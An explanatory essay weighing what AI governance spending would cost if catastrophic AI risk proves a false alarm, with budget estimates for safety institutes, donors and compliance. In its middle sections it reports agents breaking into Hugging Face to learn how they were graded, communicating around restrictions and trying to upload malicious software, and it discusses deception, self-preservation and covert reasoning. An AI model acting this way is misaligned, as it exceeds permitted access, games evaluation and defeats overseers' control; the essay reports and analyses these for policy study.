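# The opportunity cost of funding AI governance if the danger proves a false alarm

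## What counts as AI governance infrastructure, and what would make the danger a false alarm?

AI governance infrastructure is the lasting set of bodies, staff, rules and tools that oversee advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it dates from 2023 or later. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the top American laboratories, signed a statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war, according to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026). Governments, companies and donors now fund institutions meant to prevent such a catastrophe, whether from people losing control of AI systems or from people using them to kill on a vast scale.

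Work on other global catastrophic risks (risks of worldwide harm), such as pandemics and nuclear war, draws on some of the same budgets, experts and political attention as AI governance. If the AI catastrophe was never coming, money spent guarding against it might have gone to those causes or to global health instead. Whether that spending would be a loss, and how large a loss, depends first on what the governance institutions do and on what "never coming" means.

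### The parts and what they do

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and advise officials on the results. Britain has one, the AI Security Institute, and an international network links the national institutes. Independent evaluators do similar testing outside government and the companies. Auditors have the narrower job of checking whether a company has kept to the law or to its own promises. Companies usually make those promises in a published safety framework, where they describe which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find one.

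Incident reporting gives companies a way to tell an authority when a system has caused or nearly caused harm, so that others can learn from the failure. Standards turn vague duties such as "adequate testing" into procedures that two auditors could follow and agree on. International bodies try to keep different countries' rules compatible. Regulators can make any of this compulsory. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, for instance, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that need assessment (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*).

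Several of these parts were used in 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into outside systems. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of the most prominent break-in, and the AI Security Institute published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan link to both in their essay on the episode, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026).

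Technical safety research overlaps with governance infrastructure but has a different purpose. Safety researchers look for ways to make a model do what its developers intend, or to contain one that doesn't, while governance infrastructure makes somebody check, disclose or act. The three investments that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend include both kinds of work. Research into better ways of controlling agents is technical, and changing how companies are run so that they adopt existing methods is governance. Turning known methods into usable tools falls between the two. The distinction matters here because, on their account, known control methods that the company hadn't used would have prevented the most prominent break-in.

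### Opportunity cost

Suppose a family spends $600 on a burglar alarm, and no burglar ever tries the house. The opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the money, which for this family was mending a roof that leaks into a bedroom. But without the alarm, they might have bought a television instead of mending the roof. The counterfactual use is whatever they would actually have done with the money, and it may be worth much less than the best use.

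Suppose the alarm also contains a smoke detector, which is useful even if no burglar ever comes. The value of that detector is the alarm's residual value. For an AI institution, residual value is the good it does if the catastrophe it was built for was never coming. If the smoke detector alone is worth as much as the mended roof, the alarm is a no-regret measure, and the family can buy it without estimating the chance of burglary. Otherwise, the choice depends on whether that chance is above the break-even probability, at which buying and not buying the alarm are equally good.

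Staff and political attention have opportunity costs as well. An official who spends a year drafting a reporting rule for AI companies is not spending that year on a rule for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

### Four ways for nothing to happen

A false alarm here means a feared AI catastrophe that would not have happened even without the measures taken against it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without those measures. If there has been no catastrophe by 2040, four quite different histories would be consistent with that.

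| What was true of the danger | Without the institutions | Was the alarm false? |
|---|---|---|
| It never existed | No catastrophe, then or later | Yes, in full |
| It was smaller than feared | Real harm, short of catastrophe | In part |
| It was merely late | No catastrophe yet, but one still to come | No |
| The measures prevented it | A catastrophe | No |

Successful prevention is easily mistaken for a false alarm, because in both cases no disaster happens. The better the institutions work, the less anyone can learn from a decade without a disaster about whether they were needed. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, and that the institutions stop a real danger half the time. No disaster happens in 950 worlds, and the danger was real in 50 of those. An observer in one of the 950 should lower the probability that the danger was real from 10%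 to about 5%. If the institutions instead stop nine real dangers in ten, no disaster happens in 990 worlds, the danger was real in 90 of those, and the probability falls only to about 9%.

Records of evaluators finding a dangerous ability before release, and of companies then fixing it, would suggest that harm was prevented. A lack of such cases is harder to interpret. Uuk and colleagues warn that a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties may be one that no responsible researcher could run, and that weak evidence at today's level of ability doesn't limit how great the danger could be at a higher level. A run of clean test results therefore can't show whether the danger will never appear or just hasn't appeared yet.

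The danger could also prove to be only partly a false alarm. AI agents might do expensive damage to computer networks for years while people always manage to shut them down. The institutions would then have real harm to reduce, but a donor who funded them to reduce the risk of extinction would have insured against a much larger loss than the one that occurred.

### Two worlds in which the alarm is false

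There are two ways for the danger never to have existed. Progress might stall before AI systems acquire the abilities that the catastrophe requires, or AI might become powerful and turn out to be safe, with medicine, banking and government all using it without anyone losing control of it.

The same institution would do different work in each kind of false alarm. If AI stays weak, an evaluator hired to look for dangerous abilities will find few and be left with ordinary product faults. If AI becomes powerful but catastrophe was never possible, hospitals and banks will depend on it, and people who know how to test a model or trace a failure will still have plenty to do. A donor who expects a false alarm should want to know which kind to expect, although how much the work is worth is a separate question.

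As of late 2026, the weak-AI world looks much less likely than the powerful-but-safe one. It once had a lot of expert support. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. But even prominent sceptics about catastrophe no longer base their case on AI being weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They do see limits: when they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Their main point, though, is that people and organisations change slowly. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery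 while clinical trials still take years. They are describing the powerful-but-safe world, or at least one where there is time to make AI safe.

### What the agents did in 2026

Some harm has already happened, which limits what could count as a false alarm. Kapoor and Narayanan report that hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and some attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious software. Anthropic also had loss-of-control incidents.

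AI agents can escape their limits and break into outsiders' real systems. No serious participant in the debate disputes this, and the claim that the whole danger is imaginary is out of date. Whether such failures can grow into a catastrophe is still an open question.

People in AI safety mostly see the incidents as failures of alignment, the effort to give a system the aims its developers intend. They expect the problem to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw companies neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that this is primarily a security problem, but say that controlling ever more capable agents remains unsolved. They are also somewhat reassured that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, which fits what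 they call the continuity hypothesis.

If dangerous behaviour always appears first in small and clumsy forms, society can respond to the warnings and will probably avoid the catastrophe. But the clumsy incidents of 2026 may be among the last clear warnings if agents learn to hide before they become dangerous. The incidents are compatible with either possibility.

### The sceptics

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's large economic and social effects should take decades, because new methods, the products built on them and the adoption of those products each move on a different timescale. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. Throughout those decades, they argue, control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing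 share of human work will consist of exercising it. They regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, as an incoherent idea. They therefore favour resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, over drastic intervention, which they think would make matters much worse if AI does turn out to be normal. In a slide deck with the same title, Narayanan answered the question of how ready the world is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

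The forecasters at the AI Futures Project reject most of this. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough. In response to events, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in September 2026 that they had paid too little attention to risks arising while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast abilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. Though they doubt the catastrophe, they now want two kinds of governance infrastructure, liability for companies over what their agents do and standards for how companies govern themselves.

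Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome, and they have not tried to put probabilities on the others. Even if every step of their argument is right, AI that will most likely behave like electricity might still have a 5% or 10% chance of ending in disaster. Most of the people who worry about AI are worried about that chance.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and on a myth of exceptional men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists, he says, then assume that the people who build the technology must know best. He thinks the real counter-argument to the warnings concerns this framing and has little to do with numbers. His argument is a fair reason to discount what insiders say, but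 it isn't evidence that the danger is absent, since people with bad reasons for a warning can still be right.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes a cruder version of the charge, that companies issue the warnings to raise their share prices or capture regulation. He says that researchers without company ties are just as concerned, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the risk in 2013, before the company existed. This is fairly good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but like Ball's evidence, it doesn't show that they are correct.

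The complaint closest to an opportunity-cost argument comes from Semafor's technology editor. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) warns that blindly believing those who predict extinction means missing some real risks, such as economic or social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. The forgone alternative in this case is also part of AI policy.

### The reasons for concern

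The best-known evidence of expert worry is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high numbers. Alexander reports that in the 2024 round, with 1,580 researchers, over half put the chance at 10% or more and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. The 2023 survey worded its extinction question in several ways, so the rise from 5% to 10% may not reflect a change in opinion.

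Critics have questioned how much weight such numbers can bear. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey question was framed. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that the question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They ran their own survey in mid-2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked to say in their own words what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% of researchers named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. About 87% thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

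The two surveys conflict less than they seem. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may reasonably worry most about fraud, which is certain. The University College London survey found that few researchers put extinction first, which doesn't mean that few think it possible. A funder needs the probability, and neither survey gives a precise one. Fewer than 8% of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed the questionnaire, and people who work with AI have no record of forecasting extinctions. Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. The audience at a public Harvard event on the subject gave a median between 40% and 60%. The safest reading is that a substantial share of the field would not call the risk negligible.

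Both surveys also predate the break-ins, and researchers' warnings have sharpened since. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that "not unreasonable", as Ball recounts. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found an alignment nonprofit, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The historian Rutger Bregman writes in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026) that those who gave the warnings have predicted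 the course of AI far better than those who dismissed it as hype. That record is a good reason to take their forecasts of AI's capabilities seriously, but nobody yet has a record of predicting whether capable AI will turn on people.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that would help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself to other machines. For each study, they asked whether the test measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible". This describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, which could be high or low.

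The review found the broadest support for deception, with several independent demonstrations, though critics can still attribute the behaviour to artificial prompts. The two available studies of self-copying disagreed. On balance, the evidence was against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its own circumstances. No study scored well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The evidence came out weak even though, as the reviewers admit, the selection probably favoured striking positive results. However, the review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out everything the agents did in 2026.

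Uuk, the lead author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the review's advice to regulators is milder than one might expect. The review recommends sustained investment in the capacity to evaluate models, and advises regulators with limited resources not to divert them from risks backed by stronger evidence.

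## How much is spent on AI governance, and who pays?

Governments, donors and AI companies all pay for AI governance, but they differ in how they report their spending. Governments publish budgets for named bodies. Donors tend to report one figure for "AI safety", which mixes governance with technical research. A company that hires a lawyer to read a new AI law has no reason to publish the salary. Any total therefore combines published budgets with estimates, and the estimates affect it more.

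### What governments pay

Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than its American and European counterparts. It had £66 million in 2025/26, and the science ministry's research and development plans include £60 million (about $80 million) a year for it from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The ministry says this will maintain current operations, although a flat sum buys a little less each year as prices rise.

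The four-year total of £240 million is part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The settlement also funds a twentyfold expansion of public computing power for AI research and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. Within it, the institute competes for money mainly with programmes that promote AI.

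The American equivalent is very small. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress gave NIST $55 million for all its AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for the centre, according to a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's budget office puts the centre's funding at $11 million.

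Even that money may be buying less public oversight than it once did. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and now reports informally to a White House office. Some critics fear its findings will be softened to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

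The administration has requested $28 million for the centre for fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The request would increase the centre's funding but cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A separate discussion draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*.

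An authorisation only permits spending. Congress has to provide the money separately, and it hasn't yet done so for fiscal 2027. The government is running on a stopgap that expires on December 11, and the final amounts are not settled, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. For now, $10 million is the figure to use.

Staff numbers give a reasonable estimate of spending on the EU's AI Office. The office has more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people work in the two units that enforce the rules and examine the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected there in 2027.

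The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed simplifying the EU's AI law and giving the office new duties. The Commission estimated that those duties would need 53 posts, costing €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027, the first full year. The 2027 figure works out to about €146,000 per post, including overheads. At that rate, the two enforcement units cost about €10 million a year and the whole office about €20 million, or roughly $12 million and $24 million. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because most of the new posts are for contract staff, who cost little more than half as much as permanent officials.

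The Commission planned to fund most of these posts in 2027 from the AI budget of its Digital Europe programme, so here too the money would come out of other work on AI.

### What donors pay

Philanthropy for AI safety has grown much faster than the public budgets. Donors gave about $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a foundation that also funds global health and other causes.

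The early figures were counted differently. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, traces the $9 million to an estimate by the Center for Effective Altruism. It puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $46 million in 2023, and those of the second-largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, at about $30 million. An increase from $46 million to over $400 million in two years would be almost ninefold. Some of that increase may come from a change in what is counted, since the overview covers only work on risks from advanced AI and excludes subjects such as privacy and disinformation.

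The $400 million figure also comes from the funder, Coefficient, which shared it privately with 80,000 Hours. It was not public as of August 2026. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the guide's author used to work there. The guide discloses both facts, and the recent large grants make the figure believable, but outsiders cannot check it against a list of grants.

Coefficient may not manage to spend the $1 billion it has planned for 2026. Its own grantmakers say that a shortage of people to assess proposals often limits spending. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, told 80,000 Hours that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars sitting in an account for another year. The field's absorptive capacity, meaning how much money it can spend well in a given period with its existing people and organisations, is therefore already a constraint, and the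 new AI fortunes may soon bring in much more money.

Other donors' giving is harder to total. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over half of all AI safety philanthropy through 2024. If that is still true, total giving in 2026 is between $1 billion and $2 billion. Adding up what recipients report would not give a better figure, because many of them share funders. For example, the research group FAR.AI secured commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from several donors, including Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Adding that sum to the funders' own totals would count much of it twice.

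### How much of the donors' money is for governance?

Most of the biggest recently announced grants are for technical research. In July 2026, Coefficient committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the money is for "rigorous alignment research", with a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

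None of this money pays anyone to inspect a company, write a standard or collect incident reports. If the danger is a false alarm, the grant may well be wasted, but the loss should be counted under alignment research. Counting it as governance spending would be a large error, since $160 million is twice the annual budget of the British institute and sixteen times that of the American centre.

Other grants are harder to classify. Redwood Research is a technical group with a $36 million grant from Coefficient. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Investigating an accident is governance, even when a technical group does it, and Redwood could do it because donors had already paid for its technical expertise.

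The overlap also runs the other way, as Britain's institute runs a £27 million grant programme for alignment research, which it funds with its partners, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

80,000 Hours doesn't divide its totals between governance and technical work, so the governance share can only be guessed from scattered evidence. The funding overview lists nine example grants from 2023, worth $16 million in total. About half of that money went to evaluators or to groups whose work isn't technical. But the examples were hand-picked, and most of that half was a single $6.9 million grant to Epoch AI, which doesn't oversee anyone but whose research on AI trends informs governance.

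Some well-known projects that rely on donors, such as METR's measurements of what AI agents can do, clearly belong on the governance side. 80,000 Hours also credits donors with supporting the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws. That fits the definition less well, because a campaign can help to create an institution but isn't a lasting body that oversees AI. Training programmes are also harder to place, because they supply people to both sides. Some of their graduates now work in government institutes.

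A quarter to a half seems a fair estimate of governance's share of all funding except the Resolution grant. Subtracting that $160 million grant from Coefficient's planned $1 billion leaves $840 million, of which $210 million to $420 million would go to governance. If other donors give almost as much as Coefficient and divide it the same way, the upper figure rises to about $920 million. If a shortage of grantmakers instead kept Coefficient's giving at its 2025 level, the lower figure would fall to about $60 million.

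### What the laws require, and what it costs to comply

Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

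Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the other two, it requires an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's AI Act covers far more companies. According to Politis, since August 2026 chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and those who publish deepfakes have had to label them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Only providers whose models may pose systemic risks must address dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and 3% for other breaches.

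Most of the EU AI Act's requirements have little to do with catastrophe. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification and AI built into regulated products. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for standalone systems and to August 2028 for those built into products.

The Commission estimated that its simplifications could save businesses, national administrations and the public between €297 million and €433 million. If so, the original rules would have cost at least that much, but the estimate is little help in working out what it would cost to prevent a catastrophe. The Commission also made the estimate while arguing for the changes, called it initial, and did not carry out a full impact assessment.

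The cost of complying with the rules that do address catastrophe can be roughly estimated from staff numbers. The funding overview estimated that an employee at OpenAI or Anthropic cost the company about $600,000 a year including taxes, offices and computing, or roughly twice the salary. If about ten developers are large enough for the state laws and the EU's systemic-risk rules to apply, and each needs between 10 and 50 people to comply, the total would be between $60 million and $300 million a year.

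The numbers of companies and staff are both assumptions, and pay has probably risen since the overview's estimate. But the leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them to, so part of this work would have happened anyway and the laws' additional cost is smaller. The Illinois audits will add to that cost from 2028.

### The total

| Payer | Annual amount | Year | What is included |
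|---|---|---|---|
| British government | $80 million | 2026/27 | AI Security Institute, including some alignment research |
| US government | $10 million to $55 million | Fiscal 2026 | The centre alone, or all of NIST's AI work |
| European Union | $12 million to $24 million (estimate) | 2026 staff at 2027 costs | Two enforcement units, or the whole AI Office |
| Donors | $210 million to $920 million (estimate) | 2026 | The governance share of $1 billion to $2 billion for AI safety |
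| Large AI developers | $60 million to $300 million (assumption) | Once the state laws are in force | Staff to comply with state laws and the EU's systemic-risk rules |
| **Total** | **About $370 million to $1.4 billion** | **Roughly 2026** | |

Donors pay more than half of the total in both the low and high estimates. The three governments together pay between about $100 million and $160 million, so a taxpayer worried about waste has much less at stake than a donor to AI safety. The low and high totals differ by roughly $1 billion, and $710 million of that comes from not knowing how much donors other than Coefficient give and what share of all donations goes to governance. A published breakdown of Coefficient's grants would narrow the range more than any government budget could.

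Both totals omit the international bodies, the safety institutes of other countries, and the national authorities that enforce most of the AI Act within the EU. Some of those authorities may not have spent much yet, since the Commission was complaining in late 2025 that member states were slow to appoint them. The totals also omit the time that companies' engineers spend on standards committees.

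The funding overview's annual figures leave out a $665 million cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. The gift is probably larger than Coefficient's total for 2025, which was reported as "over $400 million". It could add noticeably to the donors' total, depending on how quickly the institute spends it and on what.

The years don't match exactly either. British and American budget years start in different months, and donors often announce in one year a grant that the recipient will spend over several, as with Resolution's $160 million. The totals show the scale of the spending but are too imprecise to show whether it rose or fell by a tenth.

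Britain allows the clearest comparison between spending on AI governance and investment in AI itself, because both figures come from the same government and cover the same four years. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, Greenberg reports for the technology site Digit. That is almost seven times the AI Security Institute's £240 million, and it excludes private investment.

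## Why might the institutions be worth having even if no catastrophe was coming?

In *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, the journalist Hamilton Nolan considers what happens if governments make serious plans against an AI apocalypse and the sceptics turn out to be right. His response is "So what?", because the point of the plans was to avoid an apocalypse and there wasn't one.

This is too quick. The plans also used up money, staff and attention that could have gone elsewhere. In a false alarm they are a good buy only if the institutions do enough other good, and people who believe that they do can mean two quite different things. The strong version of the argument runs like this:

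1. If the alarm is false, the institutions still do some good.
2. That good is worth at least as much as the best other use of the same money, staff and attention.
3. So the institutions are worth having whatever the chance of a catastrophe, as long as they wouldn't make a real one worse.

The weak version claims less for the side benefits and so needs more premises:

1. If the alarm is false, the institutions still do some good.
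2. That good is worth less than the best other use, so a false alarm leaves a loss, though a smaller one than the full cost.
3. If the danger is real, the institutions make a catastrophe less likely or less severe.
4. The danger is likely enough to justify risking the loss.
5. So the institutions are worth having.

Suppose the best other use of a testing institute's budget would do 100 units of good. If the institute's work on fraud and faulty products does 110 units, the institute is worth funding even if no catastrophe is coming. If that work does only 30, it cuts the loss from 100 units to 70, and someone still has to decide whether protection against catastrophe is worth that loss.

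### Fraud, break-ins and faulty products

Even if no catastrophe was coming, the most obvious use for the institutions would be to reduce smaller harms that are already happening. When the UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* presents a protocol, written with the child-safety organisation Thorn, that developers and hosting services can follow to make such misuse harder. The institute also helped shape a law that lets authorised organisations test, under strict conditions, whether a model can produce these images.

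People who can test whether an AI model will help make a pathogen can also test whether it will help with other crimes, such as emptying a pensioner's bank account. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* reports that criminals already use AI for hacking and impersonation scams.

Faulty products would be a problem even if AI stayed weak. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis-prediction tool from the medical-software company Epic. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already worked out. An outside auditor could have caught that error.

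Preparing for emergencies is also useful whether or not a catastrophe comes. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, argues that, whatever one thinks of the extreme risks, a failure or misuse of AI could soon cause a very expensive incident, such as a wave of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A government would benefit from having rehearsed its response to such an incident.

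### Knowing more before deciding

Many politicians and researchers want to wait for better evidence before regulating AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that some rules produce that evidence. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a compulsory nutrition label is process regulation. Ignorance about the risks can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone the label, since people learn what is in the food from the label.

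Evidence about AI's dangers probably won't turn up by itself. Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in 2023, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies against writing dangers down, because an opposing lawyer may read the document to a jury. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986.

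Casper and his co-authors list 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence, including national institutes, registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. None of these depends on which risk turns out to matter, so all should keep some value if the danger proves a false alarm. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only the national institute. American state laws passed since then cover several more.

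Information is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. If the danger is a false alarm, one of the most valuable decisions it could change is whether to keep spending. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents two years of official model testing as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation", and hype includes exaggerated claims of danger as well as of promise. If a mistaken licensing law would cost businesses $2 billion, an $80 million testing institute would break even by making that law four percentage points less likely.

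That sum is only an illustration, and testing is better at easing fears about today's models than about future ones. Uuk and colleagues still call better knowledge a safeguard in itself when uncertainty is deep.

### Staff, and the option to act

If AI becomes powerful and safe, governments will buy a lot of it, and they will need people who can tell a good system from a bad one. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that New York City launched a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, apparently after too little testing. Officials who had learned to test models for dangerous abilities could have tested it before launch. Whittlestone adds that monitoring AI's abilities helps a government mainly interested in economic growth, because the government also learns which applications are coming.

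The training these institutions give people would still be valuable if the danger proved a false alarm, but so would the training those people would have received elsewhere. An engineer hired to test AI models might otherwise have learned to secure hospital computers.

The last benefit is that the institutions would let a government regulate quickly later without committing it to do so. A government that already has the staff, the legal powers and a secure way to receive companies' reports can respond to new evidence in months, where it might otherwise need years.

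Institutions that let the government respond quickly to AI problems are valuable today because nobody knows whether the danger is real. If the alarm is false, they would still help with smaller surprises, such as a sudden wave of automated scams. Only that help should count as a side benefit. Including the value of being ready for a catastrophe would count it twice, first as the reason for the funding and again as an offset to its cost.

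### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for funding governance capacity now so that governments have the option to use it later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock advises American policymakers. They assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is a real possibility within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or what risks and benefits it will bring. They also assume that a technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that the capacity to provide it takes years to build.

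They then argue against two other approaches. The first is to leave AI to the market. They think supporters of this approach tacitly assume that AI will never become very powerful, since nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. The second is to impose strict rules now, before the harm appears. They object that governments are terrible at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping of music, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They conclude that governments should hold off on strict rules and use the time to prepare to write good ones.

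Most of the measures they propose are modest:

- **Reporting.** Companies would tell a government office about their safety tests and security. An American rule proposed under President Biden would in effect have had about five companies send one email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.
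- **Audits.** Once reporting works, outside auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.
- **Whistleblowers.** California already protects most employees of the leading AI companies when they report a breach of the law. SB 53 adds protection for warnings about catastrophic risks, but only for staff whose job is to assess or deal with those risks. Winter and Bullock want federal protection for anyone at an AI company who reports a serious danger, even a legal one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, and they think a company could probably have released a similar model without warning and broken no law.
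- **Hiring.** Governments would employ more experts than their present work requires, and could keep a reserve corps of private-sector specialists for emergencies.
- **Security.** Governments would write standards to protect AI companies' models from theft by foreign states.
- **Flexible law.** Agencies would update the definitions that decide which models a law covers, and Congress would not override state AI laws before it had settled on a federal approach.

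The plan is radical because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They say that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, the other 5% would justify the cost a thousand times over.

For a 5% chance to repay the cost that "thousand" times over, the benefit in the lucky case has to be 20,000 times the cost, or $1.6 trillion for an institute that costs $80 million a year. A second industrial revolution could well involve sums of that size, but the institute itself would have to make that much difference to how it went, and the essay requires only "some positive impact". Much the same argument could be made for a pandemic preparedness office, and no government can give almost unlimited money to both.

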